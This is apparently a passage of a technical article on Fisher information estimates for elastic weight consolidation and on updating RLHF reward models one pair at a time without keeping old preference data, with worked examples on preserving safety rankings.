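$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)} \left[ g_i(x,y)^2 \right], \qquad g_i(x,y) = \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The outer average is over the old inputs, and the inner average is over the possible labels, each weighted by the probability the trained model gives it. For a reward model, $x$ is a prompt with two answers and $y$ is a verdict on which is better. The formula doesn't use the annotators' actual verdicts.

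The exact version computes a gradient for every possible label of each of the $N$ old examples:

$$F_i^{\text{exact}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, g_i(x,y)^2$$

A cheaper variant does the same for a random subset of the examples, 500 in van de Ven's experiments. Another keeps all the examples but draws one label $\hat{y}_x$ for each from the model's own predictions, which is right on average but adds noise:

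$$F_i^{\text{sampled}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} g_i(x,\hat{y}_x)^2, \qquad \hat{y}_x \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The empirical Fisher uses the label $y_x$ from the dataset instead:

$$F_i^{\text{empirical}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} g_i(x,y_x)^2$$

The last two formulas look almost the same, but Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher is not a sampling estimate of the true one, because its labels don't come from the model. More data alone doesn't make the two agree; the model's predicted probabilities must match the process that produced the labels.

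The batched version adds up the gradients of a whole mini-batch $B$ before squaring. With $M$ mini-batches, it is

$$F_i^{\text{batched}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{B} \Big( \sum_{x \in B} g_i(x,y_x) \Big)^2.$$

Van de Ven suspects that this version exists because standard operations in PyTorch, a programming framework, return only the combined gradient of a batch. The popular continual-learning libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use it, so it is probably the most common version in published results. Its weakness is that gradients of opposite sign cancel. Once the model is fitted, the gradients of the whole training set sum to roughly zero, so a single batch containing all the data would give every parameter an importance of about zero.

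### Small differences in accuracy, large ones in scale

Van de Ven split each of two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), into five two-class tasks. A network learned the tasks in sequence, with a separate output layer for each task. Van de Ven tried a wide range of penalty strengths $\lambda$ for every version and ran each experiment 30 times. The table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks after training on the last one, at the best $\lambda$, and the total training time on CIFAR-10.

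| Version | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12% | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 samples | 98.93% | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled labels | 99.12% | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 99.12% | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched | 99.11% | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 85.41% | 69.53% | 627 s |

On CIFAR-10, even the worst version scores almost 14 points higher than training without a penalty, and the versions differ from each other by at most 1.6 points. Van de Ven considers the exact version substantially better, but the evidence is a little weaker than that. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so if the runs were independent, the gap between the exact and empirical versions would be about 1.6 standard errors of the difference.

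Compared with training without a penalty, the exact calculation on 500 samples adds 41 seconds, about the same as the batched version's 40, while the empirical version on all the data adds 190. When computation is limited, it is therefore better to use fewer examples and calculate the Fisher information exactly for each one, as van de Ven also advises.

On the digits, the best scores barely differ, but the batched version needed a penalty strength $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version to reach its best score. Part of the reason is probably that most code averages the loss over a batch, as Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) note in *Fishers for Free?*, and so squares the mean gradient instead of the summed gradient. If 128 gradients are independent and centred on zero, the square of their mean is on average 128 times smaller than the mean of their squares.

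A developer who copies $\lambda$ from a paper that used a different version of the Fisher estimate can effectively switch the penalty off, or make it far too strong, without getting an error message. For a reward model, this seems more dangerous than losing a point or two of accuracy, especially if the developer has deleted the old preference pairs and kept no test set that would reveal the mistake.

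### Reusing the optimizer's running average

Adam, a very widely used training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared gradients for each parameter, which it uses to set step sizes. Li and colleagues asked whether this store could replace the Fisher values at no extra cost. At training step $t$, with a mean batch gradient of $\bar{g}^{(t)}$, Adam updates the store by

$$v^{(t)} = \alpha\, v^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\, \big(\bar{g}^{(t)}\big)^2.$$

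The store is in effect a batched empirical Fisher, except that it mixes gradients computed at many earlier parameter values. At the usual $\alpha = 0.999$, a batch still has 37% of its original weight after 1,000 steps.

Li and colleagues write that the store is slightly better than the computed Fisher for EWC, but in their results tables it scores slightly lower in all three main tests: 98.6% against 99.6% on split digits, 94.5% against 94.6% on shuffled digits, and 75.3% against 76.0% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. Training without a penalty gave 95.9%, 78.2% and 61.8%. In other tests, which are closer to a reward model's situation, the network had to use one set of outputs for every task without being told which task an example belonged to. There the store scored higher on two datasets and lower on the third. Li and colleagues attribute such differences largely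 to noise and don't claim that either method is better.

These results are consistent with van de Ven's, because Li and colleagues used the empirical Fisher for comparison, and van de Ven also found almost no difference between the empirical Fisher and its batched version. Both papers support the view that, once a developer has tuned $\lambda$, it hardly matters whether the gradients are squared before or after they are summed. Neither paper compares Adam's store with the exact Fisher, so the only evidence here for a possible advantage of the exact version is van de Ven's 1.6-point difference.

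The two papers also agree that scale matters. Li and colleagues had to multiply the store by the number of examples used for the original Fisher estimate, a rule of thumb for which they have no formal justification. Without this scaling, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped to 61.5%, no better than with no penalty. But the store saved time on the shuffled digits, where loading and rescaling it took less than a second after each task, while computing the Fisher took about 1,700 seconds.

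With large models, developers must also choose where to measure the Fisher information. They often freeze a weight matrix and train only a small correction to it, the product $AB$ of two thin matrices. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, compared several penalties on such corrections to a pretrained image model that learned CIFAR-100 in stages. Final accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 83.9% with Fisher values computed once on the pretrained model, 86.4% with separate values for $A$ and $B$, and 87.9% with values for the product. Separate values don't account for how the effect of a change in $A$ depends on $B$. The last two increases are at least about as large as the gap between the exact and empirical versions in van de Ven's test, although the benchmarks differ.

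### The curvature of a preference pair

A preference pair has only two possible labels, so its Fisher information fits on one line. Let $m$ be the margin, $s = \sigma(m)$ the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label, and $z$ the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters. For the final linear layer, $z$ is simply the difference between the features of the two answers. The log-probability of the recorded label has the gradient $(1-s)z$, and that of the opposite label has the gradient $-sz$. Weighting their outer products by the model's probabilities gives

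$$F = s\,(1-s)^2 zz^{\top} + (1-s)\,s^2 zz^{\top} = s(1-s)\, zz^{\top}.$$

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use the same expression for the last layer of a reward model in *Reviving The Classics*, a paper on choosing which pairs to send to annotators.

Both gradients are multiples of $z$, so computing the true Fisher takes one gradient per pair, the same as the empirical Fisher. The usual argument for the empirical Fisher, that the true one requires too much computation, therefore doesn't apply to reward models. A developer can also compute the true Fisher for pairs that no annotator has labelled, because $s(1-s)$ stays the same if the two answers swap places.

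When the margin is a linear function of the parameters, the Fisher information is also exactly the curvature of the loss. The reason, which *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) gives for the Bradley-Terry model, is that the second derivative doesn't depend on the label. In a deep network, the curvature has an additional term:

$$H = s(1-s)\, zz^{\top} - (1-s)\, \nabla^2 m$$

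The Fisher information leaves out the second term, which averages to zero if labels occur as often as the model predicts.

The diagonal approximation describes the outer product $zz^{\top}$ especially poorly because $zz^{\top}$ has a single steep direction. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, where the approximation had a relative error close to 100% at every noise level for a small image generator whose gradients nearly all pointed along one line. A reward model's error may be smaller because summing over many varied preference pairs spreads the curvature over more directions.

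### Confident judgments leave little curvature

For correctly ranked pairs, the table compares the true factor $s(1-s)$ with the empirical factor $(1-s)^2$ and shows how much the loss rises if the margin falls to zero, where the ranking is about to flip.

| Margin | True factor | Empirical factor | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
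| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.000045 | 0.083 | 0.69 |

One pair with a margin of zero adds as much curvature as 38 pairs with a margin of 5, if their feature differences are of similar size. This weighting is sensible for choosing which pairs to label. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a label's local information about the score difference is greatest near a 50–50 split.

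Pairs that the reward model already judges confidently contribute little Fisher information, which is a problem when the goal is to protect old judgments. A developer would learn very little from one more label on a nerve gas refusal, but losing that preference would do significant harm. Collection methods that favour uncertain pairs skew the accumulated Fisher information further toward close calls.

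A large margin does offer some protection of its own, because it has further to fall before the ranking flips. The quadratic estimate of the cost takes this distance into account:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, s(1-s)\, m^2$$

The estimate multiplies the squared distance by the curvature, which falls almost exponentially as the margin grows. So the estimated increase in loss from erasing a margin peaks at a margin of about 2.4 and then declines, although the actual increase keeps growing toward 0.69. At a margin of 5, the estimate is about one eighth of the true figure.

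How much this matters depends on what limits the parameter changes. If a round is short and its learning rate is low, margins may shift by only about a point, and a pair with a margin of 5 is safer than one with a margin of 2, whatever the penalty. If training continues until the new loss and the penalty balance, the pair with the margin of 5 may be easier to flip. A confident refusal also gets some protection from the curvature of less certain refusals that rely on the same features.

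### When the model fits its labels too well

For a correctly ranked pair, the empirical Fisher is smaller than the true one by the factor

$$\frac{(1-s)^2}{s(1-s)} = \frac{1-s}{s} = e^{-m},$$

which is 0.14 at a margin of 2 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. For a pair that the model ranks wrongly, $m$ is negative and the factor exceeds 1. At a margin of −2, the empirical value is more than seven times too large. The empirical Fisher thus puts the most weight on pairs where the model disagrees with the annotators, including pairs that the annotators mislabelled.

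Over a whole dataset, these errors can cancel. Suppose the model is calibrated, so that among all pairs where it gives one answer a probability of $s$, annotators prefer that answer in a share $s$ of cases. The average empirical factor is then

$$s\,(1-s)^2 + (1-s)\,s^2 = s(1-s),$$

the same as the true one. But the average depends on a few pairs. Of 1,000 pairs to which a calibrated model gives the confidence that goes with a margin of 5, about seven have labels that contradict it, and those seven supply 99% of the total. Sampled labels have the same problem, because the model draws the unlikely label just as rarely. This is a good reason to use the exact version for safety data, where most margins should be large.

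The empirical Fisher depends on the few pairs that the reward model misranks, and overfitting eliminates these errors. If the model trains until it ranks even those seven correctly with a margin of 5, the empirical average drops to 0.000045, about 150 times below the true value. Overfitting also lowers the true value by inflating the margins. When margins grow from 2 to 5, the true value on those pairs falls by 94%, even if the model's judgments on new answers are no more reliable. Measuring the Fisher information on held-out pairs would avoid some of this inflation, and the exact version doesn't need labels for them.

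Some evidence from noisy data fits this account. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which applies EWC to emotion recognition from brain recordings, found that the empirical Fisher came close to the true one with about 500 samples. Models can rarely predict such data with much confidence, which should keep the two versions similar. The paper also warns that noise and a poorly specified model can make even the true Fisher a bad proxy for the curvature. Human preferences are noisy too, and developers who make a single pass over the data probably avoid the worst of the collapse, though repeated passes over a small safety batch are riskier.

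### Recent attempts to stop the values from vanishing

The gradients of the reward model loss shrink on pairs the model already ranks well, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as a form of implicit hard-example mining. This is useful during training, but it causes problems when a developer reuses those small gradients to measure parameter importance.

*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that the penalty stopped working when it was computed from squared mini-batch gradients of a fully trained model. It came to about one ten-thousandth of the loss on the data. The fix was to compute the values at the tenth epoch of each training phase, while the gradients were still sizeable. That restores the size of the penalty, but the values then come from a model that the developer didn't keep. A larger $\lambda$ or the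 true Fisher might have been enough. For a model that predicts a number with fixed noise, the true Fisher doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so it doesn't vanish as the fit improves.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) focuses mainly on vanishing importance. Liu and Chang show that the importance of a final-layer weight contains the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which approaches zero for confident, correct predictions. They reverse the sign of the model's output scores only while computing the importance values, so that a confident correct prediction produces a large gradient, as a confident mistake normally would.

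The test used a vision-language model that learned four tasks in sequence. One task, NLVR2, requires reasoning about statements on paired photographs. After the last task, the model trained with ordinary EWC had lost 91% of its gain on NLVR2, and its accuracy had fallen from 72.9% to 52.1%. With reversed scores, it lost 27% of the gain and ended at 66.5% accuracy. Accuracy on each new task was almost the same under both methods, so the improvement didn't come from blocking new learning.

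In image classification, the reversal raised final accuracy by as much as 53 points, but that comparison probably overstates the benefit. Liu and Chang built those experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries that van de Ven found to use the batched version of the Fisher. The exact Fisher would have been a fairer baseline because it shrinks much more slowly as the model becomes more confident.

Applied to a preference pair, the reversal replaces the margin $m$ with $-m$, and the empirical factor becomes $s^2$. This is 0.99 at a margin of 5, 0.25 at zero and 0.014 at −2. The most confident judgments now get the most protection, and pairs that the model ranks wrongly get almost none. For well-ranked pairs and small movements, the full-matrix penalty is then close to

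$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\, (z^{\top} \Delta\theta)^2 \approx \frac{\lambda}{2}\, (\Delta m)^2,$$

a charge on any change in the margin. That seems a better fit for safety judgments that should stay put, though it resists a rise in the margin as much as a fall. It also no longer approximates the old loss, so the ratio of old to new pairs can't supply $\lambda$, and the developer has to tune it on held-out pairs from earlier rounds.

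Another proposal, in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026), is to pull each parameter's estimated importance toward the average for its layer. A parameter whose estimate is close to zero by chance would then keep some protection. But if the model's confidence has shrunk the estimates across the whole layer, the average is also too low.

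## A reward model updated without stored data

The experiments described so far used digits, photographs and games. In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply accumulated curvature to a reward model. The model trains on each preference pair once, and the developer then discards the pair and keeps only its contribution to a running curvature matrix. The team, at Nanjing University, presented a revised version at the NeurIPS 2025 conference as *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*. According to its abstract, the update needs no historical data and takes the same time however many pairs came before.

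The theory uses a full matrix to protect old preferences, but the code for the language-model experiments replaces it with something much simpler, which loses most of that protection.

### A linear reward on fixed features

The theory covers a reward model in which only the last layer changes. A frozen language model turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ into a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x,a)$, called features. The score is a weighted sum of them:

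$$r(x,a) = \phi(x,a)^{\top}\theta$$

Li and colleagues mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, for which $d$ is 4,096. Training therefore adjusts 4,096 weights and keeps about eight billion parameters fixed.

For pair $t$, let $z_t$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other, and let $s_t = \sigma(z_t^{\top}\theta)$ be the probability the model assigns to the label. The loss has gradient $g_t = -(1-s_t)\,z_t$ and curvature $H_t = s_t(1-s_t)\,z_t z_t^{\top}$.

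Freezing the features keeps $z_t$ constant. The curvature of an old pair still grows or shrinks as its margin changes, but its direction stays the same, so the direction recorded in round 1 is still correct in round 20. This doesn't hold for a network whose lower layers keep training.

The standard way to include new pairs is to refit $\theta$ on all the data. The solution has no closed form, so the optimizer has to pass over the data repeatedly. According to Li and colleagues, one fit to $T$ pairs takes on the order of $T \log T$ computation. Refitting after every new pair takes on the order of $T^2 \log T$ in total, while the one-pass method takes on the order of $T$.

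### Dividing the gradient by the accumulated curvature

The method starts from a rule that Louis Faury and co-workers proposed in 2022 for a similar problem. It treats every pair as a round of its own and picks the parameters that minimize

$$\ell_t(\theta) + \frac{1}{2\eta}(\theta - \theta_t)^{\top} C_t\, (\theta - \theta_t), \qquad C_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} s_i(1-s_i)\, z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

This is the penalty of elastic weight consolidation with a running sum, a single anchor at the latest parameters and no diagonal approximation. The term $\lambda I$ slightly penalizes movement in every direction, including those that no pair has affected. A larger step size $\eta$ weakens the penalty.

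The rule computes each $s_i$ just after the update on pair $i$. The timing matters most early in training, when one update can change a margin substantially. If an update raises a pair's margin from −3 to 0, its curvature factor rises from 0.045 to 0.25, and 0.25 is the correct value for the loss at the current parameters.

Faury's rule still requires a small iterative search for every pair. Li and colleagues replace the loss on the new pair with its second-order approximation at $\theta_t$, which gives a direct formula:

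$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(C_t + \eta H_t\big)^{-1} g_t$$

If the result is longer than the theory allows, a final step moves it to the closest permitted point. The developer then adds the pair's curvature to $C_t$ and can delete the pair.

In ordinary gradient descent, the step is the gradient times a learning rate. Here the inverse matrix shrinks the step in directions where earlier pairs contributed a lot of curvature and leaves it large elsewhere, so a single mistaken label has little effect on a preference supported by many comparisons. Suppose 100 earlier pairs share one feature difference, with a margin of 2, and an annotator then labels an identical pair the opposite way. With $\eta = 1$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the update lowers the margin by 0.083. After 1,000 such pairs, the same label would lower it by only 0.008.

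The accumulated matrix also helps a developer to decide which comparisons to buy. Li and colleagues choose the prompt and the two answers with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{z^{\top} C_t^{-1} z},$$

which is large when earlier pairs reveal little about the margin in question. Pairs chosen this way pull the parameters mostly in directions where the old data have little curvature. With the full matrix in place, that should also limit how much they disturb old judgments.

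### What the error bound guarantees

Li and colleagues assume that people's labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with some true parameter vector $\theta^*$. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate satisfies at every step

$$\sqrt{(\theta_t - \theta^*)^{\top} C_t\, (\theta_t - \theta^*)} \;\le\; \beta_t, \qquad \beta_t = O\!\left(\sqrt{d}\,\big(\log (t/\delta)\big)^2\right),$$

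where the $O$ hides constant factors. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) turns this into a limit on the error in any pair's margin:

$$\left| z^{\top}\theta_t - z^{\top}\theta^* \right| \;\le\; \beta_t \sqrt{z^{\top} C_t^{-1} z}$$

If $n$ earlier pairs share the feature difference $z$ and each added curvature $c$, the right-hand side is at most $\beta_t/\sqrt{nc}$, so having four times as many pairs halves this bound on the error.

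Within its assumptions, this is a guarantee against forgetting. The matrix $C_t$ never shrinks, so a long run of coding questions can't remove the protection that safety pairs have built up. Only $\beta_t$ grows, and slowly. At $\delta = 0.05$, doubling the pairs from 30,000 to 60,000 raises its logarithmic factor by 11%. The result doesn't require the pairs to arrive in random order, so it covers rounds on entirely different subjects.

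The bound, however, rests on the strong assumption that one vector $\theta^*$ accounts for every label in every round, using features that never change. If no weighting of the frozen features reproduces people's judgments, there is no $\theta^*$ and the bound doesn't apply. This kind of misfit is one of the main reasons developers need new rounds. The theory also doesn't cover deliberate changes to the guidelines. After such a change, old and new labels would come from different vectors, and the accumulated curvature would slow the model's adjustment to the new guidelines.

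The constants are a further problem. The proof sets

$$\frac{\eta}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{84\sqrt{2}\,(dL^2 + BL^3)},$$

where $L$ is the greatest length of a feature vector and $B$ that of the parameter vector. A gradient can't be longer than $2L$, and $C_t$ is at least $\lambda$ in every direction. So with 4,096 features, one update can change a margin by at most about 0.000008, and 30,000 updates can change it by at most 0.25. A reward model trained with these settings would barely learn anything. Worst-case proofs often have loose constants, and the experiments used quite different values. But this means that the bound explains why the method ought to work and doesn't certify any reward model that someone has trained.

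Li and colleagues also compare their bound with an earlier one for refitting on all the data. Theirs is tighter by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(s(1-s))$ and is large when the reward model can be very confident. They measured $\kappa$ at 172 ± 85 during training, which matches a margin of about 5.1 and makes the factor about 13. This factor compares upper bounds, and the actual errors of the two methods may differ much less.

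### What replaces the matrix in practice

Li and colleagues avoid computing and storing the full matrix in their experiments, which they consider to require too much computation and memory. They need only the result of dividing the gradient by the matrix, and they approximate it in two steps.

Automatic differentiation, the technique that frameworks such as PyTorch use to compute gradients, can also multiply a curvature matrix by any given vector $p$. It differentiates the gradient's product with $p$, so the matrix itself never has to exist in memory. The code computes

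$$\big(\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) + \lambda_t I\big)\,p,$$

in which $\mathcal{L}$ is the current loss. The conjugate gradient method then uses such products to search for the vector $v$ that satisfies

$$\big(\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) + \lambda_t I\big)\,v = g_t.$$

It starts from $v = 0$ and improves $v$ with one product per iteration. Li and colleagues stop after at most three iterations and subtract $\eta v$ from the parameters.

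Both tools are standard, and the approximation they introduce is probably harmless. The larger change is in the matrix. The code stores no earlier pairs, so $\mathcal{L}$ can only be the loss on the current batch, and its curvature contains nothing about the old ones. The sum over earlier pairs has gone. In its place is scalar damping, a single number that resists movement equally in every direction:

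$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 \cdot \min\{1, f(t/T)\}$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the planned number of steps, and $f$ is a linear, logarithmic or cosine-shaped growth function. The base value $\lambda_0$ was 0.8 in all experiments. With linear growth, the damping is 0.08 after a tenth of the run, 0.4 halfway through and 0.8 at the end.

Li and colleagues introduce this damping term to keep the computation stable. Like the accumulated curvature, it rises during training, but its rise depends on the schedule rather than the data. A developer who plans 60,000 steps instead of 30,000 gets half the damping at step 15,000, even though the model has seen the same pairs. The damping also stops rising at 0.8, while the true sum keeps growing with every pair. Most importantly, the damping is the same for a direction that 10,000 safety pairs have fixed as for one that no pair has involved.

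The guarantee doesn't carry over to this version. The proof measures the error at each step with the current $C_t$ and adds up the changes. This sum telescopes because the curvature of each pair is added to the matrix right after the update on that pair. It no longer telescopes when the matrix is replaced by a scalar that follows a schedule.

For a single pair, the practical update reduces to a familiar form:

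$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta\,(1-s)}{\lambda_t + s(1-s)\lVert z \rVert^2}\; z$$

This is ordinary gradient descent with a step size that adapts to the pair. With a batch, the relative weight of each pair can also change, but the step is still a combination of the batch's feature differences. The full matrix can produce steps that aren't such combinations, which lets it preserve old margins by moving parameters that the new pairs don't involve.

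There is also no anchor to limit how far the parameters move in total. Damping limits only the size of each step, and each step starts where the previous one ended, so many small steps in one direction can add up to an arbitrarily large change.

### When the full matrix is affordable

The full matrix for the last layer alone is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes about 67 megabytes at four bytes each, while the frozen language model takes around 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Each pair changes the matrix along one direction, so a developer can update the inverse for each pair with about $10^8$ arithmetic operations, compared with about $8 \times 10^{12}$ to run the language model over a 500-token answer. Shen and colleagues, who use the last layer's Fisher information to choose pairs for labelling, also report high computational efficiency.

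The matrix requires too many computing resources only when the whole network is trained. Some approximation is then necessary, but a single number is the crudest one. The matrix's diagonal and the Kronecker factors used by Ritter and colleagues both retain far more information about the old data.

With frozen features, a developer can also store the feature difference of each pair instead of text or curvature. Each difference takes 16 kilobytes, so 30,000 pairs take about half a gigabyte. The developer can refit the reward model exactly from these vectors alone, without running the language model on the answers again. For more than 4,096 pairs, the full curvature matrix takes less space than the vectors, but half a gigabyte is easy to store. Features can reveal a good deal about the text, so a developer who must delete the old data for legal reasons may have to delete the vectors too. In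 that case, the full matrix is an attractive substitute.

### A worked example with two parameters

A small calculation makes it easier to see what each substitute discards. Take a reward model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which start at 1 and 0. An earlier round contained 100 safety pairs, each comparing a refusal with a dangerous answer, and all of them have the feature difference $(2, 1)$. Their margin is

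$$m = 2a + b = 2.$$

This is the best-fitting margin if about 88 of the 100 labels favour the refusal, so the old loss has no slope at the starting point. At a margin of 2, each pair has a curvature factor of 0.105. The accumulated curvature, leaving out $\lambda I$, is

$$C = 100 \times 0.105 \times \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 42 & 21 \\ 21 & 10.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

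Now a round of coding pairs arrives. Their loss is $5(a+1)^2$, which pulls $a$ toward −1 with a curvature of 10 and doesn't depend on $b$. At the starting point, the gradient is 20 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. With $\eta = 1$, the one-pass formula gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 52 & 21 \\ 21 & 10.5 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 20 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

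$a$ takes exactly the value that best fits the coding pairs. The safety margin is still $2 \times (-1) + 4 = 2$, because the increase in $b$ offsets the decrease in $a$. $b$ increases because the entries of 21 in the matrix link it to $a$, not because anything in the coding data favours a change in $b$.

The diagonal approximation sets those entries to zero and keeps 42 and 10.5. Under the formula, $a$ then moves by $20/52$, to 0.62, and $b$ stays at 0. A scalar with the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries, 52.5) assigns 26.25 to each parameter, and $a$ moves by $20/36.25$. The table also includes a scalar of 1 and training without a penalty.

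| Substitute for the old pairs | $a$ | $b$ | Safety margin | Distance $a$ has covered toward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | −1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Diagonal | 0.62 | 0 | 1.23 | 19% |
| Scalar of equal trace, 26.25 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 | 28% |
| Scalar of 1 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.64 | 91% |
| No penalty | −1.00 | 0 | −2.00 | 100% |

With a scalar of 1, the updated model scores the dangerous answer above the refusal, which is a value regression. The diagonal and the larger scalar keep the right ranking after one round, but only by blocking most of what the model should have learned from the coding pairs. Changing the strength of the penalty can't improve either result, because as long as $b$ stays at 0, the margin is $2a$, and the ranking stays correct only if $a$ has covered less than half the distance.

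If more rounds bring the same pull, the accumulated curvature on $a$ grows by 10 each round. With the diagonal, the safety margin falls from 1.23 to 0.71, 0.33 and 0.05, then turns negative in round 5. With the scalar of equal trace, it falls from 0.90 to 0.27 and turns negative in round 3. The margin turns negative when the new rounds' total curvature on $a$ exceeds that of the substitute for the old data. In round 5 the totals are 50 and 42 for the diagonal, and in round 3 they are 30 and 26.25 for the scalar. The scalar's margin still turns negative in round 3 if each round's curvature is spread evenly over both parameters, as a true scalar would require. With the full matrix, the margin stays at 2 throughout.

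Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, so their updates consist of many small steps. At that rate, with the damping at its maximum of 0.8, the ranking in the example flips after 749 steps on the coding loss, compared with 693 without damping. The difference is small because the coding loss has a curvature of 10, far more than 0.8. If the curvature were 0.1, the flip would take nine times as many steps with damping as without it. The protection therefore depends on the size of the damping relative to the curvature of the new loss, regardless of the old pairs.

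The full matrix has its own weakness, because its solution moves the parameters a long way and relies on two large changes cancelling out. Suppose later training alters the lower layers slightly, so the feature difference of the safety pairs becomes $(2, 0.5)$. Their margin is then zero at the full matrix's solution, $a = -1$ and $b = 4$, but still 1.23 at the diagonal's solution, where $b$ never moved. The margin can also disappear on a new safety prompt whose features differ a little from those in the old data. Joint training on the old and new pairs would have the same risk on new prompts, since it reaches the same parameters in this example. A better matrix would not reduce that risk, so developers need more varied safety pairs.

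Adding $\lambda I$ back reduces the margin reached with the full matrix. With $\lambda = 1$, the update stops at a margin of 1.76 instead of 2, which is still well above the margin reached with the diagonal.

In this illustrative example, the model has only two parameters, all the safety pairs lie in one direction, and the coding pull overlaps heavily with that direction. In a layer with 4,096 parameters, the overlap could be much smaller, in which case every method would forget less. The example shows only that a scalar can lose a ranking that the full matrix keeps. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in real reward models.

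### What the experiments measured

Li and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four answers to each from various models. GPT-4 rated the answers, so the labels reflect an AI model's judgment rather than people's. In the version with pairs, each pair contains the highest-rated answer, labeled as preferred, and one chosen at random from the other three.

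In the first test, the researchers trained a reward model on 30,000 randomly drawn pairs in batches of 32. The one-pass method reached a lower loss and a higher accuracy on held-out pairs than standard gradient descent, most clearly over the first 10,000 pairs. When the researchers combined both methods with the Adam optimizer, the one-pass method's lead was smaller. They suggest that Adam already uses some curvature information. This fits the formula for a single pair, in which the practical update differs from gradient descent mainly in its step size. A well-chosen step size can speed up learning without helping to preserve old preferences.

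In the second test, each method could use only 6,400 pairs, about a fifth as many. Some methods drew them at random, and others selected the most informative ones. The table gives the accuracy on held-out pairs and the training time, averaged over five runs.

| Choice of pairs | Update | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Refitting on all pairs so far | 69.5% ± 0.5 | 4,876 s |
| Active | Refitting on all pairs so far | 69.8% ± 0.4 | 4,982 s |
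| Random | One pass | 69.0% ± 0.6 | 1,456 s |
| Active | One pass | 70.4% ± 0.3 | 1,489 s |

The full method was 0.6 points more accurate than active selection with refitting and took 30% as long. When both methods used random pairs, which isolates the effect of the update, the one-pass method was half a point less accurate than refitting. Both gaps are about as large as the variation reported in the table, which suggests that one pass performed about as well as refitting. The gain in accuracy seems to come from how the method chooses pairs, which raised the one-pass result by 1.5 points.

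The time saved is large, but it might be smaller against a stronger baseline. Li and colleagues explain that refitting is slow because it has to recompute all the selected pairs. With a frozen language model, refitting could compute the pairs' features once and reuse them.

The conference version of *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* adds experiments with a second model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a second dataset, Mixture2. It reports that the results on both models support the approach, which makes it less likely that the speed and accuracy are peculiar to Llama. The results have no bearing on forgetting, because accuracy on a general test set doesn't show which judgments a reward model has gained or lost.

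Random sampling also makes forgetting unlikely in these tests. Every batch has roughly the same mixture of subjects, so training on the latest pairs reinforces what the model learned from earlier ones. A reward model could therefore pass even if its update method had no safeguard against forgetting.

### Twenty batches in sequence

The test closest to a series of rounds simulates a deployed system. Li and colleagues split a set of UltraFeedback prompts into 20 chunks and processed them one after another. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model. After each chunk, it produced 64 answers with different random seeds. A selection strategy then picked answers to form new preference pairs, which updated both the reward model and the policy. A separate reward model with eight billion parameters supplied the preferences treated as true.

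Li and colleagues' strategy first discards answers that are unlikely to be the best, given the uncertainty in the scores. It then picks the two remaining answers whose comparison would be most informative. Policies trained this way earned higher average cumulative rewards and won more comparisons than those trained on random answers, on the best two, or on the best and the worst. In another comparison, the strategy did better than direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model.

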